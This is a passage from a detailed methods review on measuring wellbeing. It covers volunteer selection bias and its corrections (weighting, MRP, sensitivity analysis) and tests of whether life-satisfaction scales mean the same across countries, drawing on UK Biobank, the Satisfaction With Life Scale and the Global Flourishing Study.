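| Low | Unhappy | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |
| Low | Happy | 1,000 | 6% | 60 |
| High | Unhappy | 1,000 | 6% | 60 |
| High | Happy | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |

Among the low-income volunteers, 60 of 80 are happy, or 75%. Among the high-income volunteers, 100 of 160 are happy, or 62.5%. A researcher would conclude that higher income is associated with less happiness. People on low incomes had less reason to join, so those who did were more likely to have the other reason for joining, happiness. Epidemiologists call participation a collider here because income and happiness both affect it.

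The distortion depends on how income and happiness combine to affect participation, not only on whether each has an effect. If high income tripled the chance of joining for happy and unhappy people alike, 18% of the last group would join, and 75% of volunteers at each income level would be happy.

*Correcting for volunteer bias in GWAS increases SNP effect sizes* describes a clean genetic test for self-selection. Outside the sex chromosomes, sons and daughters are equally likely to inherit any given genetic variant from their parents, so these variants should not predict a person's sex. Yet they do slightly in UK Biobank and among customers of the testing company 23andMe, where people have to participate actively, but not in datasets that enrol people more passively. The likely explanation is that some variants affect willingness to take part differently in men and women.

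For everyday traits, the most thorough test is *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering* (van Alten, Domingue and colleagues, 2024). UK Biobank invited 9.2 million people aged 40 to 69, and 5.5% took part. The paper compares these volunteers with 687,491 census respondents of the same ages who lived in the areas UK Biobank recruited from. All 21 associations examined differed between the two groups. In the census, people in poor health were 50 percentage points less likely than other people to have paid work, but the gap was 30 points among the volunteers. People born before 1950 were about 5 points more likely than younger people to report poor health in the census, but slightly less likely in UK Biobank.

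Other results are more favourable to the defence. Van Alten and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of risk factors for death in UK Biobank and in representative health surveys, which concluded that volunteer bias mattered little. When they applied weights, their own estimates for such risk factors mostly changed little. The exception was physical inactivity, where inactive people's death rate was 34% higher than very active people's before weighting and about twice as high after.

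*Participation bias in the UK Biobank distorts genetic associations and downstream analyses* (Schoeler, Speed and colleagues, 2023) also found that some estimates were affected much more than others. Weighting changed estimates of how much genes account for differences in traits by at most 5 percentage points. However, the correlation between employment status and health was −0.06 among the volunteers and −0.25 in a representative survey. After weighting, half of the genetic variants identified for loneliness had effects at least 20% larger, while two-thirds of those identified for depression and anxiety had effects at least 20% smaller.

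So the defence holds for some associations but not others, and it fails most clearly for those involving health, work and age, which all matter to wellbeing. Van Alten and colleagues point out that researchers can't correct the resulting collider bias by adding the traits that influence participation as controls in a regression.

Studies that follow the same people before and after a change avoid some of these difficulties, because fixed differences between people cancel out. Hicks, Althoff and colleagues (2019), in *Best practices for analyzing large-scale health data from wearables and smartphone apps*, recommend looking for natural experiments in app data, and describe step-counting contests that raised users' physical activity by 23% while they lasted. But such contests may not have the same effect on people who would never install the app. Similarly, if extra income raises satisfaction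 most among poor people and few of them join a study, the study can estimate the effect correctly for its volunteers but understate it for the population.

### Weighting by the chance of joining

The graduates example used one trait. Inverse probability weighting extends the idea to many by estimating each volunteer's chance of taking part and giving more weight to those with a lower chance.

Researchers first need a dataset that represents the population and shares some questions with the volunteer data. Van Alten and colleagues used the census, which had a response rate of 95%. They combined the volunteers and census respondents into one dataset and fitted a model to predict which source each person came from. The model used about ten characteristics, including age, education, employment, region, home ownership and self-rated health. The categories of these characteristics and their pairwise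 combinations gave 4,820 possible predictors, from which an automatic procedure selected the useful ones. The researchers gave more weight to volunteers who, according to the model, were less likely to take part, then calculated averages and associations from the weighted data.

On average, the weights removed 87% of the bias in associations between yes-or-no traits. This overstates how well the method works, because the traits in the test had also helped to build the weights. Weights built without the two traits under study removed about 69%. The lower figure is the better guide for wellbeing, since a census doesn't ask how satisfied people are. It may still be too high, because traits such as employment and housing are easier to predict from other census answers than satisfaction is.

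Weighting makes estimates less precise because it makes a few people count heavily. In the analysis by Schoeler and colleagues, weights ranged from 0.02 to 50 times the average. They calculate the effective sample size by scaling the weights to average 1, then dividing the number of people by one plus the variance of the weights. In the graduates example, 100,000 volunteers would have an effective sample size of about 52,000. For UK Biobank, van Alten and colleagues calculated an average effective sample size of 157,000, or 32% of the original size.

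That figure assumes that the weights have removed all the bias. Meng's effective sample size also accounts for any bias that remains. For weighted averages, the middle term of the identity becomes √((1 − *f* + *CV*²)/*f*), where *CV* is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their average. Uneven weights make this term larger, so weighting reduces the error only if it lowers the correlation enough to compensate. If a correlation of just 0.005 remained after weighting, UK Biobank's half a million volunteers would be worth only around 900 random respondents for estimating an average.

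Weights made for one study don't suit another. Kambara, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing Representativeness in the All of Us Cohort Using Inverse Probability Weighting*, built weights for 310,533 participants in the US programme All of Us. These volunteers reported worse health than the population, whereas UK Biobank's reported better health. The researchers compared the associations between ten traits with those in a national health survey, and weighting raised the fit (*R*², where 1 is perfect) from 0.74 to 0.96. The same ten traits were again used to build the weights. Only 51% of the people selected for the national survey before the pandemic completed an interview, and 35% of those selected later. If people who avoid research also avoid national surveys, the weights will copy the survey's bias.

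Better records can let weighting account for more traits. *Determinants of Life Satisfaction and Mental Wellbeing in the Danish General Population* used weights that Statistics Denmark built from administrative registers. Besides age, sex and education, the weights accounted for income, home ownership, visits to the doctor and hospital contacts. People who see a doctor often may be in distress that age and education don't reveal. Few countries have registers as complete as Denmark's, and a chatbot provider would know much less about most of its users.

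Wearable data need a further correction, because weights for the full All of Us cohort don't account for who shares Fitbit records. The programme has begun to give devices to people from underrepresented groups. *11 million days of longitudinal Fitbit data reveal novel future health insights* reports that these participants walked less and more often had low incomes than participants who already owned a Fitbit. Fewer of them had a full year of data, so handing out devices improves recruitment more than retention.

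*Population differences in wearable device wear time* found that, among 11,901 participants, those with depressive or anxiety symptoms wore their Fitbits less. Weighting people by age and income can't recover the data missing from days when they felt too bad to put the device on, or their missing answers to experience-sampling prompts.

### Predicting the answers of people who didn't join

Unlike inverse probability weighting, which models who takes part, multilevel regression with poststratification (MRP) models the answers. According to *Harnessing population diversity*, the statistician Andrew Gelman introduced it to correct election polls for differences between the sample and the electorate.

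Researchers first fit a model that predicts a person's answer from traits such as age and education. *Ethical acceptability of human challenge trials* used the method to estimate what American adults think of trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Its categories for age, sex, education, income and race alone define 1,200 groups, and a typical survey has few or no respondents in many of them. The multilevel part of the model pulls the estimate for a sparse group towards the pattern in similar groups. If only two low-income women over 65 with graduate degrees have answered, the model relies mostly on the answers of other older people, women and graduates.

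The second step is poststratification. Researchers multiply the predicted answer for each group by the number of people in that group in the population, add up the results and divide by the total population:

estimate = (*N*₁*Ŷ*₁ + *N*₂*Ŷ*₂ + …)/*N*

where *N*₁ is the size of the first group and *Ŷ*₁ is its predicted average answer.

MRP works better than weighting for small groups, and it can produce estimates for places that a survey barely reached. *Estimating the determinants of health literacy for policy prioritisation* combined a skills survey of a different population with current data on the residents of one London borough. A provider could do something similar for countries where it gets few replies. It would have to assume that people with the same traits give the same answers in both places, which is doubtful if cultures differ in how they use a scale. MRP also needs a new model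 for each question, while one set of participation weights can be used for every question in a dataset.

Both methods correct for selection on recorded traits if the model is good and some people of every relevant kind have joined. They correct for selection on unrecorded traits, or on wellbeing itself, only to the extent that the recorded traits predict the missing information.

### When wellbeing itself decides who answers

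No method can fully correct for selection on wellbeing without outside information, but researchers can work out how much this selection could change their estimates. Andridge did this for the vaccine surveys, using a method that also works for answers on a scale.

The method starts by predicting each respondent's answer from traits that are also known for the population. The prediction serves as a proxy for the answer. If people who didn't respond have a lower average on the proxy than people who did, they probably have lower wellbeing as well. How much lower depends on a number *φ* (phi), which the researcher has to choose. At *φ* = 0, taking part depends only on the proxy, and the usual corrections are enough. At *φ* = 1, it depends on the answer itself. The estimated difference in average answers between nonrespondents and respondents is

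*σ* × *d* × (*φ* + (1 − *φ*)*r*)/(*φr* + 1 − *φ*)

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the respondents' answers, *r* is the correlation between proxy and answer among respondents, and *d* is the gap between the two groups on the proxy, in standard deviations.

Suppose that respondents average 7.0 with a standard deviation of 2, that *r* = 0.4, and that nonrespondents are 0.2 standard deviations lower on the proxy. The nonrespondents' estimated average is 6.84 at *φ* = 0, 6.6 at *φ* = 0.5 and 6.0 at *φ* = 1. If hardly anyone responded, these are also the estimates for the population. With a weaker proxy (*r* = 0.2), the lowest estimate falls to 5.0. The range of estimates is therefore wide when traits predict life satisfaction poorly, as it should be, because the researcher then knows little about nonrespondents.

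For the vaccine surveys, Andridge found that the method would have shown the direction of the error and given useful limits on its size. But if respondents and nonrespondents have the same average on the proxy, the estimated difference is zero whatever *φ* is. The method would therefore detect no bias in a sample that matched the census on every trait, even if only cheerful people had joined.

Meng's identity allows a cruder check without a proxy. Suppose the 100,000 volunteers average 6.3 and a provider wants to conclude that the population's average is above 6. A correlation of 0.015 between joining and the score would be enough to make that conclusion wrong. In a population split between people at 8 and people at 4, this correlation would arise if about 1.15% of the happier group and 0.85% of the other group joined, making happier people 1.35 times as likely to join. In SHARE, people who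 were often happy were 1.2 times as likely to consent as people who were rarely or never happy. Selection of that strength would raise the volunteers' average by about 0.2 points, less than the 0.3 needed to overturn the conclusion. But SHARE's members had already agreed to take part in a long-running survey, and selection could be stronger among people who had not.

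## How researchers test whether answers mean the same across cultures

A researcher with one answer per person can't tell whether people in one country are more satisfied than people in another or just give higher numbers. With several questions about the same thing, the researcher can at least check whether the gap between the countries is similar on each. If the countries' average scores are equal on four questions but a point apart on a fifth, the fifth may have a problem, perhaps in its translation.

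The formal version of this check is a test of measurement invariance. Questions are invariant if they relate to what they measure in the same way in every group.

### A model of the answers

The test treats satisfaction as a latent variable, which means that researchers infer it from the answers to several questions. For question *j* in group *g*, a person's answer is

*Y*(*j*, *g*) = *ν*(*j*, *g*) + *λ*(*j*, *g*) × *η* + *ε*

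Here *η* (eta) is the person's level of the latent variable. The intercept *ν* (nu) is the answer expected when *η* is zero, and the loading *λ* (lambda) is how many points the answer rises when *η* rises by one. The error *ε* covers everything else that affects the answer, such as misreading the question. The latent variable is whatever the answers have in common, which need not be welfare. If a scale leaves out something that makes a life go well, testing the answers won't show that it is missing.

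*Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2023) sets out which comparisons each level of invariance permits. The weakest level is configural invariance, which means that the same questions reflect the same latent variable in every group. It would fail if five statements formed a single scale in one country but split into two in another, one about the present and one about the past. Configural invariance alone doesn't allow researchers to compare any numbers across groups.

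Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, meaning that a one-unit increase in satisfaction raises the answer to a given question by the same number of points in every culture. Researchers can then compare associations, such as how much satisfaction rises with income, if they also assume that income affects the answers only through satisfaction. If rich people agree more readily than equally satisfied poor people that they "would change almost nothing" about their lives, the estimated association will be wrong even with equal loadings.

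Scalar invariance also requires equal intercepts. Groups with the same average satisfaction then give the same average answer to every question, so researchers can compare averages across groups.

### What unequal intercepts and loadings do

Suppose that people in countries A and B rate five statements from 1 to 7, that all loadings are 1, and that true satisfaction averages 5 in both countries. In A, all the intercepts are 0, so the average answer to every statement is 5. In B, statements 4 and 5 have intercepts of 0.5, so their average answers are 5.5. B's average score is (3 × 5 + 2 × 5.5)/5 = 5.2, which is 0.2 points higher than A's even though true satisfaction is the same. With 1,000 respondents in each country and a standard deviation of 1.3, this gap would be more than three times its standard error, so it would look like a real difference in satisfaction.

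An error in the intercepts cancels out when researchers measure change within a country. If true satisfaction rises by one point in both countries, A's score goes from 5 to 6 and B's from 5.2 to 6.2. An error in the loadings still distorts the measured change. If both countries start with a score of 5 but statements 4 and 5 have loadings of only 0.5 in B, the same rise in satisfaction lifts B's score by (3 × 1 + 2 × 0.5)/5 = 0.8 points. A provider that tested a chatbot in both countries would wrongly conclude that it helped people in B less.

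Comparing individuals is harder still. Sočan, in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, shows that scalar invariance doesn't guarantee that two people from different groups with the same total score have the same expected level of the latent variable. That also requires the groups to have the same average level and equally reliable scores. Every score includes some random error, so the best estimate of a person's level lies between their score and their group's average. Suppose that satisfaction accounts for 80% of the variance in scores, and that two groups average 5.5 and 4.5. If a person from each group scores 5, the best estimates are 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 5.5 = 5.1 for the first and 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 4.5 = 4.9 for the second.

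### How the test works

Most researchers use multigroup confirmatory factor analysis. Software searches for the loadings, intercepts and other parameters that best reproduce the averages and covariances of the answers in each group. The researchers first let loadings and intercepts differ between groups, then require equal loadings, and then equal intercepts as well. Each restriction can only worsen the fit, so they check by how much.

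In the example, if the intercepts must be equal, a single difference in satisfaction has to account for the answers to all five statements. The best-fitting difference is 0.2 points, so the prediction for B is 0.2 too high on three statements and 0.3 too low on the other two.

The traditional measure of misfit is the chi-square statistic, but in a large sample a chi-square test rejects equality even when the differences are trivial. Researchers therefore rely more on fit indices. The Comparative Fit Index (CFI) compares a model with a baseline in which the questions are unrelated:

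CFI = 1 − (excess misfit of the model)/(excess misfit of the baseline)

The excess misfit is the chi-square statistic minus the degrees of freedom, because chance alone would produce misfit roughly equal to the degrees of freedom. If the excess is 10,000 for the baseline, 150 with equal loadings, and 400 with both equal loadings and equal intercepts, the CFI falls from 0.985 to 0.960 when the intercepts are made equal. The Root Mean Square Error of Approximation (RMSEA) is another index, which measures misfit per degree of freedom and is lower for better models. Bratt (2025), in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, cites the usual thresholds, under which a restriction should not change the CFI by more than 0.01 or the RMSEA by more than 0.015. The CFI's fall of 0.025 in this example would count as a failure of scalar invariance.

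A model with equal intercepts can fit badly even when the average score is correct. If one statement's intercept were 0.5 too high in B and another's 0.5 too low, the errors would cancel and B's average score would be correct, but the model would fit even worse than in the original example.

### When equality fails

Leitgöb and colleagues note that survey data rarely support full invariance. The usual remedy is partial invariance, which lets some loadings or intercepts differ between groups and keeps the rest equal. The software estimates how much the fit would improve without each restriction. Researchers remove the restriction with the largest estimated improvement, refit the model, and repeat until the fit is acceptable. By a common rule, at least two questions must keep equal loadings and intercepts across groups. Leitgöb and colleagues report that a few studies found this insufficient,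 while a later and more detailed simulation found it sufficient under a range of conditions.

The questions that stay equal are called anchor items, because they define the common scale. *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (2026), for example, sets the average for White respondents at zero and uses anchor items to place other groups relative to them. This works only if the anchors really are comparable. The same answers from A and B give three different results, depending on which statements the researcher trusts:

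| Statements treated as comparable | Estimated difference in satisfaction (B minus A) |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.5 |
| All five | 0.2 |

Researchers can reproduce the averages perfectly by assuming either that statements 1 to 3 are comparable across cultures or that statements 4 and 5 are, so they can't use fit to choose between these assumptions. They also can't just choose the larger set, because a poor translation could affect three statements as easily as two. They need other evidence, such as interviews about how people understood each statement.

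Freeing parameters one at a time becomes unwieldy with many countries. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026) describes a 12-question scale for which scalar invariance failed and the software found no acceptable solution for a partial model. The researchers instead used the alignment method, which lets every loading and intercept differ between groups. It then chooses each group's average and spread so that as few parameters as possible differ by much.

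Alignment does this by penalizing each gap so that several small gaps add up to a larger penalty than a few large ones. If the penalty is the square root of each gap, a true difference of 0 between A and B leaves two gaps of 0.5, for a total penalty of 1.41. A difference of 0.5 leaves three gaps of 0.5 (2.12), and a difference of 0.2 leaves five smaller gaps (2.44). Alignment therefore estimates the difference as 0, which gives the smallest total.

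Leitgöb and colleagues, who include the method's developers, acknowledge that this is correct only if the simplest pattern is the true one. As a rule of thumb, they expect alignment to work when fewer than 20% of the parameters differ, though it can also work when half do. A Bayesian alternative assumes many small differences that cancel out, and pulls them towards zero. With only five statements, researchers can hardly tell which assumption is closer to the truth.

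Wellbeing data show why researchers need such methods. *Evaluating measurement (non)-invariance of the Secure Flourishing Index* analysed answers from 124,993 people in 23 countries. The index has 12 questions in six areas, and this structure was largely the same everywhere. But for every question, at least one parameter differed in at least one country, and the intercepts of five questions varied with age. *Life satisfaction around the world* (Swami, Stieger and colleagues, 2025) tested the Satisfaction With Life Scale for invariance across 65 nations.

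### What the test can't detect

None of these methods works for a single question, such as the Cantril ladder or the OECD's question about life satisfaction. Padgett (2026), in *A penalized heteroskedastic ordered probit model for DIF (measurement invariance) testing*, explains that one question yields only an average and a spread for each country. But the model has at least four unknowns: the loading, the error variance, and the latent variable's average and variance.

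Padgett proposes a partial workaround. The method assumes that the boundaries between answer categories are the same everywhere, estimates each country's average and spread, and penalizes differences between countries. Countries that still stand out are candidates for a closer look. On a question about happiness, Indonesia, Japan, Mexico and Turkey stood out under a wide range of penalties. The method doesn't show why a country stands out. Indonesians, for example, gave unusually high answers, but Padgett acknowledges that they may be happier or may tend to answer higher on such questions.

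Several questions don't help either if people shift all their answers in the same way. Suppose that people in B answer every statement as if they were *c* units more satisfied than they are. Their expected answer is

*ν* + *λ*(*η* + *c*)

which is exactly what the model predicts for people who really are *c* units more satisfied. The statements agree with each other, so the test finds scalar invariance and the researcher reports a false difference. Adding more statements won't reveal the shift if it affects them too. To detect it, researchers need outside information, such as how people in each country rate the same fictional person's life.

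Bratt found that a change in survey method probably affected answers in the European Social Survey, which asks about trust in other people and in political institutions. During the pandemic, nine of the 31 countries in the survey's tenth round replaced interviewers with questionnaires that people filled in themselves. Reported trust dropped in those countries and recovered in the next round, while countries that kept their interviewers saw no such drop. People may give more flattering answers to an interviewer. The countries were not assigned at random, so trust could really have fallen in those nine, but a real fall and recovery is unlikely to have matched the change of method in each of them.

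Alignment did not detect the problem. Among 23 countries that took part in all three rounds, 6.9% of the parameters for social trust differed between countries in the tenth round, compared with 7.6% in the round before and 11.4% in the round after. The results for political trust were also slightly better in the tenth round than in the others.

### Does a failed test rule out a comparison?

Leitgöb and colleagues write that invariance "simply guarantees that the measures at hand can be compared". This is too strong, because an invariance test can miss a shift that affects all of a group's answers uniformly. Researchers disagree more about whether they may compare countries after the data fail a test.

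Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Invariance*, argue that answers may be comparable across countries even when they fail tests of invariance. Their main reason is that if most people in a country choose 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale, their answers have little room to vary and correlate only weakly. The loadings then look lower than in a country where answers are spread out, even if people in both countries understand the questions identically. Welzel and colleagues also found that failed invariance made no difference to how their measures related to other variables, and they consider those relationships a better test of whether a measure works.

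They also see some scales as sums of separate parts rather than signs of one latent variable. Bratt's example is that a survey can measure alcohol consumption by adding up drinks, even if people who drink more wine don't drink more beer. This reasoning suits an index that adds up health, income and friendships. It is less convincing for the Satisfaction With Life Scale, whose statements all ask people to judge their life as a whole.

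Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that Welzel and colleagues give too little theoretical reason for treating measures of values as sums of parts. They add that some factor models are designed for answers in ordered categories and can handle bunching near the end of a scale. They also object to judging a measure by its links with other variables, because comparing those links across countries already assumes the measure is comparable. Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, make a related objection, which the example of A and B illustrates. B's scores are all 0.2 points too high, but this doesn't change their correlation with income within B.

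Responding in *Against the Mainstream*, Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023) offer a mathematical proof that different averages on closed scales can make the standard test fail. The proof supports their claim that a failed test doesn't show that people understood the questions differently. It doesn't show that the averages are correct, and on that point Meuleman and colleagues have the better argument. Welzel and colleagues also argue that averaging over a whole country removes most measurement error, but this removes only random error, so the 0.2 points in B would remain however many people answered.

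Robitzsch and Lüdtke, whose work Bratt discusses, argue that comparing countries does not require invariance. When questions show different gaps between two countries, every estimate depends on which questions researchers trust, and the plain average of all five is as legitimate as any other choice. Dropping questions can also change what a scale measures. With many countries, researchers using partial invariance may compare country A with B on one set of questions and A with C on another. Robitzsch and Lüdtke still find the tests useful for understanding data quality, but think that excluding a question requires more than a statistical reason.

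Researchers can't avoid this choice, but some choices have better support than others. If translators find that statement 4 uses a weaker word for "satisfied" in B, researchers have a good reason to leave it out. Without such evidence, they could report that B leads A by 0 to 0.5 points, depending on the statements used, instead of giving one figure.

The choice of method matters more in some datasets than in others. Bratt compared simple country averages with alignment scores, using answers from 546,954 people in 39 countries. Within each round of the survey, the two correlated at 0.983 or higher across countries, so correcting for differences between questions barely changed how countries compared. But for changes in political trust within Belgium, the correlation was only 0.786. The simple averages also had narrower margins of error, which Bratt thinks understate the uncertainty.

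Such high correlations show only that differences between individual questions had little effect. In the tenth round, when nine countries had stopped using interviewers, simple averages and alignment scores still correlated at 0.994 or higher, because a shift in every answer affects both.

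## Life satisfaction scores across countries

Swami and colleagues tested the five statements of the Satisfaction With Life Scale for invariance across more nations than anyone before them. Their data come from the Body Image in Nature Survey, for which 253 scientists collected answers from 56,968 people in 65 nations and 40 languages between November 2020 and February 2022. The survey ran in more than one language in six countries, so the researchers compared 72 national groups.

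### The result across 65 nations

The five statements formed a single scale in every group, with nearly equal loadings. Requiring equal loadings lowered the CFI by 0.022, just over the limit of 0.020 that Swami and colleagues adopted for comparing many groups. Requiring equal intercepts as well lowered it by another 0.108, more than ten times the limit of 0.010. People in different countries who are equally satisfied therefore seem to answer at least some of the statements differently.

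The researchers used the alignment method to find where the differences were. Each statement's loading was comparable in at least 55 of the 72 groups, but its intercept was comparable in only 38 to 47, depending on the statement. All five statements had comparable loadings and intercepts in just seven groups: Cyprus, Lithuania, Serbia, Slovenia, and the people who answered in English in Canada, the Philippines and the United Arab Emirates.

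The test for equal intercepts also failed between language versions in each of the six multilingual countries, though only narrowly in Canada, China and India. Translation may be the cause, but different groups of people also answered each version. In China, those who answered in Cantonese were 20 years old on average, and those who answered in Mandarin were 35. In the Philippines, no women answered in English, while 73% of those who answered in Tagalog were women. Age and gender are unlikely to explain much of the failure, because intercepts were close to equal between men and women, and between age groups, when the researchers pooled all countries.

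### How the researchers still ranked countries

Swami and colleagues first dropped Iraq and Nigeria because these two countries contributed a large share of the misfit for the size of their samples. They also dropped people who answered in Arabic in the United Arab Emirates, whose answers to the five statements were too weakly related to form a reliable score. They then chose "In most ways my life is close to my ideal" and "I am satisfied with my life" as anchor items and let the other three statements vary freely.

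In the resulting ranking, French-speaking Canada, Israel, and Bosnia and Herzegovina came highest, at 1.25 to 1.44 standard deviations above the United Kingdom. Taiwan, Japan and Ukraine came lowest, at 0.05 to 0.19 below it. The alignment method produced a similar ranking, with an agreement of 0.92 on an index where 1 is perfect.

The anchors are weaker than this agreement suggests. Even with only two statements held equal, the CFI fell by 0.014 and the RMSEA rose by 0.029, both more than the researchers' limits for equal intercepts (0.010 and 0.015). The first anchor's intercept was comparable in 38 groups, fewer than for any other statement. The researchers still chose it because they also considered its loading and a second index of invariance. Both rankings also use the same answers, so they could share an error even if they agree closely.

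Swami and colleagues are cautious about the ranking and recommend against using plain scores on the scale to compare the averages of nations or languages. Their abstract gives a more favourable impression by reporting partial scalar invariance "across all but three national groups", which a reader could take to mean that the scale passed in 69 of 72 groups. Hopwood, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Life satisfaction in three Namibian cultures*, go further and credit the study with "good evidence for scalar invariance". Swami and colleagues did find good evidence for equal loadings, but their results on equal intercepts mainly show that the full scale fails.

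### Who took part in the test

The study's respondents were also self-selected. Its researchers recruited whoever they could reach, mostly online, and kept no record of how many people declined. At least 55% of respondents had a university-level education, and another 21% were still studying full time. All 360 Japanese respondents were women, as were 88% of the French-speaking Canadians.

In 17 of the 72 groups, the researchers mistakenly used a 5-point scale instead of the usual 7-point one. They later converted these answers to the 7-point scale, so that "strongly agree" became 6.8 rather than 7. A supplementary test found comparable intercepts for the two versions, but different people had answered each version, mostly in different countries. Bosnia and Herzegovina, Taiwan and Ukraine, three of the six groups at the ends of the ranking, had used the 5-point scale.

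Volunteers like these could make the scale look more comparable than it is, if educated people who use the internet understand the statements in similar ways wherever they live. The Namibian study suggests this can happen. In 2019, its interviewers approached speakers of Oshiwambo and Khoekhoe in towns and villages, and a third group in and around the capital filled in an English questionnaire. Of the 1,912 participants, the Oshiwambo speakers were the poorest and least educated, and 32% of them had no income.

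Among the Oshiwambo speakers, agreement with "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing" was almost unrelated to the other four answers. Hopwood and colleagues explain that living one's life over is an English idiom that translators struggled to convey and participants found puzzling. When the researchers dropped the statement, the other four passed the test of equal intercepts across the three language groups, although the shorter scale still fitted poorly among Oshiwambo speakers by the RMSEA.

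An online survey would have missed many of these people. Swami and colleagues started with only three countries from sub-Saharan Africa and dropped Nigeria, which left Ghana and South Africa. The respondents in Ghana were 22 years old on average, and 84% lived in towns or cities.

### Which statements cause the trouble

Swami and colleagues cite a review of earlier research, published between 1985 and 2016, in which the scale failed to reach scalar invariance in 10 of 11 cross-national studies. Most of these studies compared only two or three countries, so the failures don't come only from testing dozens of groups at once.

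*Measurement Invariance of the Satisfaction with Life Scale Across 26 Countries*, by Jang, Kim and colleagues, analysed answers collected from 7,004 managers between about 2003 and 2005. Managers are an unusual group, but their similar jobs remove some of the differences that complicate other comparisons. All three statistical methods used showed equal loadings across countries but unequal intercepts for the second, fourth and fifth statements. The researchers therefore compared countries on the first and third statements, the same two that Swami and colleagues later used. Chile scored highest, and Spain and Bulgaria lowest.

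Swami and colleagues also describe the largest earlier study of young people, which covered adolescents in 24 countries and found partial scalar invariance in only nine. Its data spanned a decade, and recruitment methods varied between countries, so some of the lack of invariance may come from how researchers ran the surveys.

There are plausible explanations for each troublesome statement. Swami and colleagues suggest that "excellent" in the second statement, "The conditions of my life are excellent", may imply a higher standard in some languages than in others, or that people in some cultures may not consider excellent conditions necessary for a satisfying life. The fourth and fifth statements are about the past. Jang and colleagues cite a study by Shigehiro Oishi in which Chinese students agreed with these two less than American students did, even after allowing for overall satisfaction.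 Oishi argued that East Asians tend to understate past achievements out of modesty. Alternatively, people who value constant self-improvement may judge their past by a higher standard than they had at the time.

Translation can't be the only cause, because scores can also fail to be comparable between countries that share a language. Norambuena-Paredes, Polanco-Levicán and colleagues (2025), in *Factorial Invariance of the Satisfaction with Life Scale (SWLS)*, gave the same Spanish version to 522 students in Mexico and 339 in Colombia. Three judges from the two countries had checked the wording for local expressions and found nothing to change. The loadings were equal, but the intercepts differed for every statement except the third. The Mexican students attended public universities and the Colombian students private ones, so social background may explain part of the difference.

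This result is a problem for the rankings, because both large studies used the first statement as an anchor. The third statement, "I am satisfied with my life", has the best record of invariance, but its intercept differed in 25 of the 72 groups in the 65-nation study. A researcher who relied only on that statement would be back to a single question, which cannot be tested for invariance.

People may also have different things in mind when they judge their lives. Swami and colleagues describe a study that asked students what life satisfaction means. German students focused on basic needs, such as having a place to live, while Chinese students mentioned good living conditions, such as a high income. In an older study, elderly men in the United Kingdom talked mostly about adjustment and contentment, and elderly men in India about closeness to their children.

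Whether such differences count as errors depends on what the scale is for. Diener designed it so that respondents would apply their own standards, and on that view a German who thinks of housing and an Indian who thinks of his children are both answering correctly. But a researcher who wants to know whose life goes better by one shared standard can't tell from the two scores.

### Comparisons within one country

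Scores on the scale are much more comparable between groups within a country than across nations. Joshanloo (2022), in *Do Cross-Group Differences in Life Satisfaction Reflect Measurement Bias or True Differences*, tested the scale on 5,369 members of a Dutch panel that drew households at random from the population register. Intercepts were equal between men and women, four age groups, three levels of education, people of Dutch and of foreign background, and people who did and did not find the survey difficult or unclear. Requiring equal intercepts never lowered the CFI by more than 0.006, compared with 0.108 across nations.

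The comparison by background is the most relevant to culture. People with a foreign background averaged 4.8 on the seven-point scale, and those with a Dutch background averaged 5.1. Joshanloo concludes that such gaps are real differences in satisfaction, not measurement errors. The test doesn't fully support this conclusion, because it would miss a shift in all five answers. The foreign-background group also combines people from many countries, whose differences may cancel out, and everyone in it was willing to fill in online questionnaires every month. Still, the result makes it unlikely that the two groups understand the statements differently.

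A scale that gives comparable scores for girls and boys in one country may not do so in another. *Measurement Invariance and Construct Validity of the Satisfaction With Life Scale (SWLS)*, a study of adolescents in 24 countries, reports equal intercepts for girls and boys in the pooled data, but full scalar invariance in only 10 of the countries taken separately. The pooled results that Swami and colleagues report for gender, age and the two answer scales could hide similar failures in individual countries.

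Researchers can compare how satisfaction relates to other variables when loadings are equal across groups, and these relations also vary within countries. In Namibia, the correlation between satisfaction and income was 0.33 among Khoekhoe speakers, 0.29 among English speakers and 0.15 among Oshiwambo speakers. The correlation between satisfaction and self-rated health was 0.23 among both Khoekhoe and English speakers and 0.07 among Oshiwambo speakers. Hopwood and colleagues suggest that status in a rural Oshiwambo community may depend less on education and steady employment. A model trained on the English speakers' data would overestimate how much income matters for the Oshiwambo speakers' satisfaction, even when the scale is comparable across groups.

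### The Global Flourishing Study

Better sampling removes some of these doubts. For the Global Flourishing Study, the polling company Gallup interviewed 202,898 people in 22 countries, mainly in 2023, and plans to follow them every year until 2027. The samples were designed to be nationally representative, but Gallup's recruitment methods varied across countries, depending on which survey panels already existed. Samples range from 1,473 people in Turkey to 38,312 in the United States, so Americans make up almost a fifth of the total.

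The researchers also took more care over wording than most. *The development of the Global Flourishing Study questionnaire* describes how local survey experts reviewed the questions and how interviewers asked people in each country what they understood by them. The interviews covered every language except in India, where they covered two of 11. Even so, the paper warns against treating the questions as identical across countries and says that comparing cultures was not the study's main purpose. The researchers treat the study as 22 closely related studies. They analyse each country separately and then combine the results, so the questions must be similar but need not be identical.

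*Evaluating measurement (non)-invariance of the Secure Flourishing Index* found only partial invariance in the 12-question index at the core of the questionnaire. Every question differed in at least one country, but this is an easy threshold to meet with 23 countries, and it gives little indication of how large the differences were. The relations between the index's six areas, such as health and close relationships, also varied, so combining them into a single total may suit some countries better than others.

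That analysis used answers from the study's second year, which included about 62% as many people as the first, even with an extra country. Some of the missing people probably dropped out. If those who left were less satisfied, the sample would shift towards more satisfied people, even if Gallup had drawn it well at the start.

In *The psychometric network of individual flourishing across nationally representative samples*, Zambelli, Tse and colleagues used the first year's data to estimate the link between each pair of the 12 answers after accounting for the other ten. Most links were positive, but their strength varied between countries, especially for those among life satisfaction, happiness and mental health.

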